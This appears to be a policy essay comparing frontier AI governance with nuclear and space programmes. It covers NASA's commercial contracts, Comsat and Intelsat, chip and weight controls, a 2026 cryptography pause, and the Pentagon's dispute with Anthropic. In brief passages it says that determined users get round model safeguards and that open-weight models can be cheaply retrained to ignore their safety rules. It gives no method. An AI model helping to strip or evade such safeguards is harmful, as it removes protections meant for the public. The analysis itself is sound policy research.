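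Boeing's fixed-price contract protected taxpayers from most of the extra costs. Boeing's share passed $2 billion in 2025, while problems with Starliner's 2024 flight cost the government about $200 million, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Under a cost-plus contract, the government would have paid nearly all of these costs.

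NASA did not own Boeing's Starliner, but it had to decide whether the spacecraft was safe enough to carry its astronauts, and it had bought only limited rights to look inside the project. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a June 2026 report by the agency's inspector general, found that NASA had been overconfident because of Boeing's long experience, had accepted an unrealistic schedule, and had not used the access it did have to Boeing's flight simulator data. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in December 2025, said that "limited-touch" contracting had left the agency without the knowledge to certify a spacecraft for people.

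NASA's wish for a second supplier made this worse. The agency admitted in February 2026 that the aim of having two companies had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during the 2024 mission and just after it. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap. It had wanted competition so that it could drop a bad supplier, but it became reluctant to let the worse of the two fail.

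NASA had also made extra payments to Boeing on top of the fixed price, partly to keep the company in the programme, according to NASA officials. In 2019 the inspector general concluded that $187 million of these payments had been unnecessary. The 2026 report questioned another $127.9 million, for flights that NASA had authorised too early, and advised the agency to delay payments until it had certified Starliner. NASA agreed with that advice (Howell 2026, *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope*). Three months later it announced plans to order a fifth and a sixth Starliner flight. The next flight will carry no crew, and NASA does not expect to put astronauts on Starliner again until 2028 (Xinhua 2026, *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner*). NASA plans to retire the station around the end of 2030.

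Similar contracts produced such different results that the contract alone cannot explain SpaceX's success. The main advantage of these contracts for NASA was that it could back two companies and needed only one to succeed. This approach works best when the buyer can describe the result in advance and check it, as with a tonne of cargo delivered to a station. NASA has done less well with fixed prices for newer things. The cost of its contracts for small robotic Moon deliveries rose by $208.2 million, and delays averaged at least 14 months, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *Auditors Flag Cost Overruns, Safety Gaps in NASA’s Moon Lander Programs*. In 2022 NASA hired two companies to supply spacesuits, on schedules less than half the average for recent NASA programmes given in The Journal of Space Commerce's *NASA OIG*. One of them, Collins Aerospace, withdrew two years later.

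### Dependence on one supplier

NASA hoped to create a competitive industry, but SpaceX carried out 85% of American launches in 2025, according to a Politico report excerpted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026). It also carried out 11 of that year's 12 national security launches, according to Washington Technology's *Blue Origin rocket explosion shows ‘fragility’ of national-security launch plans* (2026). Even NASA's backup depends on SpaceX. Cygnus, which NASA pays for as an alternative to Dragon, lost its own rocket after Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut off the supply of engines and first stages. It now flies on Falcon 9, according to NASA OIG's *Unlocking the Future Space Economy Through NASA’s Commercial Crew and Cargo Transportation*, so a problem with that rocket could ground both spacecraft.

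SpaceX also owns Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites that provides internet access. Russian hackers disabled much of Ukraine's military satellite communication when Russia invaded in February 2022. Two days later a Ukrainian minister appealed on Twitter to Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, and the company switched on Starlink over Ukraine within hours. Ukrainian soldiers soon relied on it to direct drones and artillery. SpaceX, several governments and private donors paid for the equipment.

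That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage to the waters off Crimea so that explosive drone boats could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, saying that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major escalation of the war. The US government was also worried about escalation and might have refused too. But the Pentagon did not sign a contract for Starlink in Ukraine until 2023, and before that it had no agreement with SpaceX specifying where the service had to work. The decision was therefore left to the owner, who normally has residual control over whatever a contract does not cover.

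The dependence became a domestic problem on 5 June 2025, when Musk and President Donald Trump quarrelled in public over a tax and spending bill. Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would immediately begin retiring Dragon, then the only American spacecraft able to take astronauts to the International Space Station and back. He withdrew the threat within hours. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, urged the president to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president emergency powers over industry. Trump did not do so, and officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts over the following weeks concluded that the government needed most of them.

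Neither man could easily have carried out his threat, because SpaceX needed the government's money and the government needed the rockets. But SpaceX is becoming less dependent on the government. Its launch business lost about $657 million in 2025, and Starlink was the only profitable part of the company. Starlink accounted for about 79% of Falcon 9 missions in 2026, up from 54% in 2020, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets* (2026). At least seven spacecraft companies have heard that Falcon 9 has no room for them until 2028 or 2029.

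Many military satellites do not fit Starship, Falcon 9's planned replacement. The U.S. Space Force recently tried to book launches for three missions, but SpaceX declined and no other company offered to fly them, according to *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program* (Boggioni, 2026), which again cites Politico. The government can hold SpaceX to the launches it has already bought, such as 18 that the Space Force ordered for $1.6 billion and expects by the end of 2027, but it has no contract that obliges the company to keep making Falcon 9 after that.

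The alternatives to SpaceX are in poor shape. The Pentagon has chosen two other companies for its most important launches: Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, and United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Blue Origin has yet to fly one of these launches, and one of its New Glenn rockets exploded on the launch pad in May 2026. In November, a United Launch Alliance Vulcan rocket failed ten minutes into a flight. New rockets will take time, since established makers typically missed their first launch dates by two to four years, according to market research cited in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* (Novelly, 2026).

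The government pays a premium to keep SpaceX's rivals in business. In October 2025 it awarded SpaceX $714 million for five launches and United Launch Alliance $428 million for two, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards ULA, SpaceX $1 Billion for Seven Launches*. That is about $143 million a launch for SpaceX and $214 million for its rival, though the missions differ. The Pentagon has also made $150 million loans to two smaller companies, Stoke Space and Rocket Lab, as Werner (2026) reports in *SpaceX's Rivals Are Already Filling The Void Left By Falcon 9*. Payload's *State of the Space Industry 2026* (2026) reports that a Senate bill would stop NASA from buying more than half of its launches from any one company. NASA would find that limit hard to meet while the other rockets are grounded.

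The milestone contract is only partly to blame for this. NASA twice hired two companies, and SpaceX got so far ahead mainly because it learned to land and reuse its rockets, which no contract required. But NASA helped pay for Falcon 9 without asking for a share in the company, a right to build the rocket elsewhere or a say in when production would end. Those terms would have made private money harder to raise, and in 2006 few people would have thought them worth having from a company that had never reached orbit.

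### A company founded by statute

The chartered company is an older answer to the same problem. By 1962 engineers knew that satellites could carry telephone calls and television across oceans. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, wanted to own them, and that July it paid NASA to launch its experimental satellite, Telstar. A group of Democratic senators led by Estes Kefauver wanted public ownership. They argued that taxpayers had paid for the rockets and much of the research, and that Congress was about to give the benefits to a monopoly. They filibustered the bill to charter a private satellite company until the Senate voted to end debate, for the first time since 1927.

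The Communications Satellite Act, which President John F. Kennedy signed in August 1962, created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) as a for-profit company, not a government agency. The president named the people who set it up. In 1964 Comsat sold ten million shares at $20 each, half to communications companies and half to the public. AT&T bought 29% of the company, and the government bought no shares.

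Comsat's board had 15 directors. The communications companies elected six, the other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three with the Senate's consent. The Act gave those three no special powers, so the other 12 could outvote them. Most of the government's influence came through federal agencies. The Federal Communications Commission regulated Comsat's prices and made it buy equipment competitively. The State Department advised it on negotiations with foreign countries, and NASA launched Comsat's satellites at cost. NASA had also paid for the Syncom satellites, which proved the design Comsat used for its first satellite, Early Bird, in 1965.

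### Intelsat's shares and votes

A satellite over the Atlantic is useless without a ground station on each side, so Comsat needed foreign partners. In August 1964 the United States and ten other countries founded Intelsat, a joint venture that would own the satellites. Each country named a body, usually its state telephone service, to invest and vote on its behalf. Comsat represented the United States.

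Members voted in proportion to their shares, which were initially set to match their expected use of the system. Comsat, which also managed the system, began with 61%, western European countries had 30.5% between them, and Canada, Japan and Australia had the rest. Everyone's share would shrink as new members joined, but Comsat's could not fall below 50.6%. Comsat could block any decision, but to pass an important one it needed the support of other members holding at least another 12.5% of the votes.

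The Europeans accepted these terms because only the United States could launch the satellites and they wanted to learn the technology. They also negotiated a second agreement, which took effect in 1973 and based each member's share on its use of the system. A country responsible for 5% of the traffic put up 5% of the capital, received 5% of the return and had 5% of the votes on the board. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes, however large its share. If the board was not unanimous, an important decision needed the support of either at least four members with two thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the members. Governments also met in an assembly that dealt with general policy, where each had one vote. Comsat gradually handed over management to an international staff.

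Intelsat worked very well as a way to build a worldwide system quickly. Its satellites carried pictures of the first Moon landing to much of the world in 1969, and its membership eventually passed 140 countries. Poor countries got links that no private company would have built for them alone. Some researchers have proposed Intelsat as a model for governing AI.

The United States also used its control of launches to protect Intelsat from competition. In the early 1970s France and West Germany needed an American rocket for their experimental Symphonie satellites, and Washington agreed to launch them only if they did not compete commercially with Intelsat. France cited this condition to persuade its neighbours to pay for a European rocket, Ariane, which by the mid-1980s was taking much of the world's commercial launch business.

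### Into private hands

The case for a single shared system weakened in the 1980s. Undersea fibre-optic cables could carry calls more cheaply on busy routes, and private companies wanted to launch their own satellites. President Ronald Reagan allowed competitors in 1984, and one of them, PanAmSat, launched its first satellite in 1988. PanAmSat complained that Intelsat had legal immunities as a treaty organisation, and that many of Intelsat's owners were state telephone monopolies that decided whether rivals could enter their markets. Intelsat's managers also complained, because their commercial decisions needed the agreement of a board full of governments' representatives.

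In March 2000 Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it became a private company. The same law let the defence company Lockheed Martin, which already owned 49% of Comsat, buy the rest. Lockheed completed the purchase that August and soon broke Comsat up. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company, and its members received shares in it. A small treaty organisation remained to make sure the company kept serving poor and remote countries.

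Four private equity firms bought Intelsat in 2005 for about $3 billion plus its existing debts. The company borrowed heavily under them and their successors, and owed about $15 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in May 2020. Its satellites kept working throughout. In July 2025 SES, a satellite operator in which the state of Luxembourg holds about a third of the votes, bought Intelsat for $3.1 billion, partly to compete with Starlink.

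## How closely frontier AI resembles nuclear power and spaceflight

Congress could reserve atomic energy for the federal government in 1946 because the government already owned the plants. It could license private rocket launches because nobody can launch a rocket in secret. Frontier AI has only some of the features that made these arrangements workable.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Space launch | Frontier AI | What AI's position favours |
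|---|---|---|---|---|
| First builders | Government, using contractors | Governments, using contractors | Private companies | Licensing |
| Scarce physical input | Fissionable material | Launch sites, large rockets | Advanced chips | Licensing, while training needs many chips |
| Copying | Easy for designs, hard for bombs | Easy for designs, hard for rockets | Easy for the finished model | Strict security under any owner, with a small advantage for a state monopoly |
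| Civil and military uses | Partly separate | Similar rockets, different payloads | Same model | Licences with conditions on use |
| Customers | One for bombs, dozens for reactors | Few, mainly government at first | Hundreds of millions of people | Licensing |
| Visibility of accidents | Usually high | Very high | Often low | Any arrangement that puts officials inside developers |
| Pace of change | Decades per reactor design | Years per rocket | Months per model | Several developers under flexible rules |

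### Builders, buyers and uses

The US government built the first bombs and Moon rockets partly because nobody else could pay for them. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $27 billion in today's money and that of reaching the Moon at $318 billion. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) puts each programme's peak spending at about 0.4% of the country's annual output. Levin and Maas thought private companies could not afford an AI project on that scale, then about $80 billion a year, but six years later Anthropic raised about $118 billion in a single month.

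Private money on this scale removes one of the main reasons for the state to go first and limits what public money could add. Levin and Maas argue that extra money speeds up research only when scientists have divided the problem into parts that many teams can work on at once. They suggest that spending even 40% of American output on a bomb in 1932 would probably not have produced one by 1935. Frontier AI has evidently reached the point where extra money helps, but investors are already supplying it.

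Government was also the first big customer for some of the technology behind AI. The Apollo programme and the Minuteman missile took more than 95% of the chips made in 1965, Cuéllar and colleagues report, and that volume helped chipmakers improve their factories before they entered the larger commercial market. Frontier developers already have a commercial market, so a government contract gives officials less influence over them than NASA had over SpaceX in 2008, when the company was almost out of money. That favours licensing, as does the fact that a state monopoly would have to run a huge consumer business or close it.

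Physics helps separate civil from military uses of uranium. Fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5% uranium-235, too little for a nuclear explosion, while the uranium in a typical uranium bomb is about 90% uranium-235. Congress could therefore let companies run reactors while the state kept the weapons. Engineers adapted several early satellite launchers from missiles, but an inspector can tell a satellite from a warhead.

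A frontier model has no such dividing line, because the same weights can help one customer repair software and another break into it. Developers monitor what customers do and train models to refuse dangerous requests, but determined users sometimes get round both safeguards. A government that wanted to monopolise only the military uses would probably have to take the civilian product as well. Restricting a model's more dangerous abilities to licensed users would be less drastic, but it would depend on software safeguards much weaker than the physical barrier between reactor fuel and a bomb.

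### Hidden accidents and rapid change

AI failures may be harder for outsiders to detect than rocket explosions, which are plainly visible, or nuclear accidents, which are difficult to hide for long. In April 1986 workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. An AI failure may leave evidence only in the developer's own records. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, were using its model to attack about thirty organisations. The public learned of the attacks two months later, when Anthropic disclosed them.

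The Federal Aviation Administration can ground a rocket after a crash because it knows about the crash. An AI regulator would need a law requiring developers to report incidents, and probably its own staff inside the companies to check the reports. A state owner would have this access automatically, but the public might learn even less, as when the US government secretly released radioactive iodine at Hanford.

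AI's fast pace of change makes both state ownership and licensing harder. France built reactors quickly under public ownership by repeating a few designs for years. AI developers replace their models every few months, so a single state builder would have fewer chances to benefit from repetition. It would also lose more if it chose the wrong method, as the US government did when it abandoned its uranium centrifuges in 1985. That favours having several developers. Writing a federal rule often takes years, so licensing rules could lag behind the models. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal obstacles to AI regulation, consider this a serious weakness of licensing. Performance-based rules, like those for rocket launches, would go out of date more slowly.

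### Chips and enriched uranium

The most popular comparison between AI and nuclear technology likens chips to enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and both come from so few factories that a government can oversee the whole supply. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that monitoring chips is feasible largely because this industry is complex and concentrated.

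A government could count chips as they leave the factory, require buyers to report resales, and inspect large data centres, which show up in satellite images and electricity records. This is easier than guarding plutonium in one respect, because a small loss matters much less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, while a frontier training run takes tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a small city.

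AI chips are harder to track after they are sold than nuclear material. They give off no radiation, and a developer can rent chips in another country over the internet without importing any. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range is evidence of poor accounting, and nuclear inspectors would treat similar uncertainty about plutonium as an emergency.

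Rapid gains in training efficiency weaken the comparison further. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months. If a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to produce today, then after four years at that rate, or six halvings, about 1,600 of the same chips would be enough. A developer could hide that many in an ordinary office building. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has never fallen nearly as fast. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that much more efficient methods probably exist, because people learn from far less data than current models need. Better chips would also make a data centre easier to hide, because they would use less electricity for the same work.

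Nuclear controls faced a slower version of this problem. Centrifuges let countries enrich uranium in much smaller buildings than the American wartime plants, and Pakistan and Iran both built centrifuge plants in secret. Controls on uranium became harder to enforce but still had some use.

How much this matters for AI depends on what a government fears. If it fears that a rival will have better models, chip controls can work for a long time, because the leader also benefits from cheaper training and can spend the savings on larger models. But if it fears a fixed ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, the controls only delay its spread.

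Publishing a model's weights removes even that delay. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 2,000 chips to train the model behind its R1 system, then released the weights in January 2025. A single server with eight newer chips can run it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can skip the original training and retrain the model to ignore its safety rules at comparatively little cost. Governments have never faced this problem with enriched uranium, which can't be downloaded.

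Theft has a similar effect. The weights of a large model fill roughly a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit office connection. Nuclear accounting compares the recorded stock with what is actually there, which is how the Atomic Energy Commission noticed the missing uranium at Apollo. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a stocktake would not reveal the theft. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that even Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through chips, accept that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

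Chips still limit what a thief can do with a stolen model, since running thousands of copies of a large model takes thousands of chips. But counting chips is more useful for finding out who is building the next frontier model than for containing one that already exists. This supports requiring a licence for anyone with a very large data centre. It gives less support to a state monopoly, because the state could own every such data centre in the country and still not control models that had already been stolen.

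### The cryptography dispute of 2026

If the state cannot fully control the chips or the weights, it might try to control knowledge. A dispute in late 2026 tested this approach. Cryptography protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that would take an eavesdropper far too long to solve. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that during 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on such problems. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

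They seem to have complied. A Reuters report in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that all three had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

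Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the federal post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. In their statement, the companies did not mention a pause, but they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument against one, published the day before.

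*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of dangerous findings but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser argues that codes earn trust by surviving attempts to break them, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. She has a commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, but independent discovery is a real problem for the NSA, since the two companies worked separately and both found weaknesses. Independent discovery also defeated secrecy about the hydrogen bomb in 1979.

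Secrecy is also more useful here than it was in 1979. A reader of Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb still needed plutonium and a large industry to build one, whereas somebody who learns how to break a code may need only computers. But defenders can replace a weak code, while a city has no comparable defence against a hydrogen bomb, so even a few months of secrecy help if people use them to change their systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to new codes in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Attackers may still be able to read encrypted messages they have already recorded.

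This justifies keeping the details secret for a while. The case for stopping the research is weaker, though Goldwasser does not fully answer the fear of theft, since ending it would leave no discovery to steal. The harm from a pause depends on how close the competition is. One source in Geo News said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates apply to cryptography, a delay of nearly two months would use up about two thirds of the lead.

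The NSA was also considering more permanent rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a right to see important findings first. Some foreign cryptographers might then lose access to their own work, much as the 1946 Act shut out Britain. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, called this the nationalisation of AI-enabled encryption research and predicted that foreign companies would do whatever Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the government was right to make decisions about code-breaking.

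Officials obtained the pause without owning a developer or issuing a licence. This weakens the case for nationalisation, at least while companies are willing to co-operate. But VandeHei compares the NSA's wider role to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. Outsiders cannot judge whether it had good reasons. The NSA also has a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's, because it may want to exploit abroad the same weaknesses that it should help Americans to fix. A licensing law could at least define the agency's powers and give developers a way to appeal.

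### Nuclear secrets inside a model

The government may already have some legal power over AI that produces information about nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model's answer could break the law even if the model assembled it entirely from public sources, because Restricted Data is secret from its creation. They add that an open-weight model's weights might themselves be Restricted Data if users can extract nuclear secrets from them. A developer that keeps its weights private can filter the answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret.

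Zhang and Henderson's argument relies heavily on the court order against *The Progressive*, which is weak authority because no higher court reviewed it. Guilt also depends on what a person intended or had reason to believe, so a prosecutor would have to show what the model's developer knew. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could count as evidence. If courts agreed, the most candid companies would face the greatest legal danger, which would discourage them from warning the public.

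Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that there is much to protect. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so one trained without nuclear secrets has none to reveal. Her argument addresses leaks, but not the possibility of reconstructing secrets from public information. Morland had no secret documents either, and in 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. Models can help find new weaknesses in cryptography, so they are evidently not limited to repeating their training data.

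Government and industry have dealt with the problem mostly by co-operating. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that looks after nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The two later built a filter that distinguishes harmless nuclear conversations from worrying ones. It classified 96% of 300 artificial prompts correctly, CDO Magazine reports, but a persistent user can keep trying until it makes a mistake.

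Only the state knows all the secrets, so only it can properly check whether a model has worked them out. It can do this under any form of ownership, but it would need to test open-weight models before release, because nobody can recall published weights.

Extending Restricted Data to AI research in general would be much harder. Mark and Scher conclude that the constitutional right to free speech probably protects research and algorithms but not weights. A law that made AI research secret would count as a restraint on publication, which courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the government proves a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. In the 1990s a federal court ruled for Daniel Bernstein, who had challenged a rule requiring him to get a licence to publish an encryption program, but the Supreme Court never settled the question. American law therefore makes it easier to license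 the release of a model than to keep the ideas behind it secret. The state could avoid part of this difficulty by employing the researchers, since people who accept a clearance also agree to secrecy.

### Arguing from so few cases

Researchers use the nuclear comparison more carefully than politicians usually do. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them use it for concepts such as deterrence, for warnings about what failed, or to show that governments have seriously considered radical ideas. She argues that these uses do not require AI and nuclear technology to be very similar. But her sample probably overrepresents favorable views of the comparison, because she included only works that used it to make recommendations, and scholars who thought it worthless had less reason to write such works.

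The comparison is least useful as a template. Many people have proposed an IAEA for AI, but most of the researchers in Hatz's review stress that software is harder to inspect than uranium and changes faster than an international agency can respond. They also tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, since AI is a general technology and not one kind of weapon. Proposals for domestic safety rules transfer better to AI. For example, the rule that a developer should have to show that its risks are below a set limit does not depend on how a reactor works. Hatz sorts the literature into early development, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety. Ownership is not one of her categories, and researchers seem to have given it less attention.

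A more basic objection is that nobody can test whether more countries would have got the bomb if reactors had been private in 1946. Spaceflight is a second case, but hardly an independent one, because the same government ran both programmes during the Cold War, developed large rockets partly to carry nuclear warheads, and copied its insurance scheme for launches from the one for reactors.

People also tend to remember the projects that worked. The Manhattan Project and Apollo suggest that a determined state can achieve a breakthrough by funding it heavily. But the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative, which Levin and Maas describe as an attempt at human-level AI, spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 and fell far short. Cuéllar and colleagues prefer to compare AI with cars, which private companies built while governments provided roads, licensed drivers and eventually set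 safety standards. The choice of precedent can decide the answer in advance, since a comparison with cars will probably lead to licensing and one with the bomb to a state monopoly.

Some lessons depend less than others on how closely AI resembles nuclear power and spaceflight. Evidence from reactors, rockets and airlines supports the claim that an agency will overlook risks in an industry it has to promote, and the reason for this would apply equally to AI. The argument that the state should own frontier AI because it owned the atomic bomb depends more on the resemblance, since it rests on one case.

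## What a US takeover of an AI company would require in law and money

The US government can put heavy pressure on an AI developer without owning it. To take one over, it would need Congress to pass a law, and the Constitution would require it to pay the owners. Anthropic alone would cost nearly 5% of a year's national output, about five times the share spent on the Manhattan Project.

### Contracts, exports and clearances

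The government's mildest power is choosing what to buy. An agency can put conditions in its contracts, and a company that dislikes them can decline the work. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so that no supplier could forbid a military use that the law allows. Contract terms give the government limited leverage over a supplier with many other customers. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and by late 2026 the company was spending $200 million on computing about every two days.

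Export controls also apply to companies that sell nothing to the government. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends a controlled technology abroad or shares it with a foreign citizen inside the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of the most advanced unpublished models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, days before companies had to comply. A similar rule on training methods could bar a developer's foreign researchers from its main work until officials approved them.

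Classified government work requires a security clearance. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance, and courts rarely question a decision to refuse or withdraw one. Losing its clearance would end a developer's classified work but not affect its commercial business.

### Compelling a company to sell

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed for the Korean War, is stronger because a company can't simply decline. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the president can make a company fill a defence order before its other orders. The Pentagon uses this power regularly. If chips were short, the Pentagon could use it to put military users of a model ahead of everyone else.

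The Act also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminium, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

For AI, the legal dispute is about whether the government would be demanding an existing product or a new one. If the government wants a model without the developer's contractual limits on use, it can argue that the weights are the same and only the terms of sale would change. The developer can reply that it sells no such service, and the Act's regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

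Forcing a developer to retrain a model would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could respond that the Act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has become sceptical of broad powers based on ambiguous laws, and a developer could argue that the order violated its freedom of speech by making it build a model with values it rejects. In 2016 a federal judge in New York refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, although the government relied on a weaker law in that case.

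None of these powers transfers ownership. The original Act let the president requisition property, but Congress let that provision lapse in 1953. When Steve Bannon urged Trump to seize SpaceX under the Act in 2025, it no longer gave the president that power.

*The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to subsidise industries they favour. In September 2026 Trump said that the Act and other existing laws already gave him enough power to deal with threats from AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that nobody had tested the Act against a frontier developer and that it was due to expire in December.

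### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government came close to such a test in February 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through its contract. It could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping that use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

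In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the Pentagon would be treating the company as a danger to national security in the first case and as essential in the second. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

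The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act. On 4 March Anthropic received formal notice of the "supply chain risk" label. That morning the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, had written to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

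The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, and that the government no longer defended most of its claims. The government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with the company, but agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

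In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. At a hearing in May the government's lawyer said the problem was trust, because Anthropic might add new restrictions later. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a customer who distrusted Claude could stop buying it, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). On 25 September the court ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. The majority held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, and it rejected Anthropic's free speech claim. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation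 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The best argument for the government comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or limit a critical technology creates a military risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink to Crimea shows that the risk is real. That risk is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a company that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude for its accounting.

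On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major panel rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin's ruling was still in effect when the appeals court ruled, so the position seems to be much as MeriTalk described it in April: the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but other agencies can use it, and contractors can use it for everything else.

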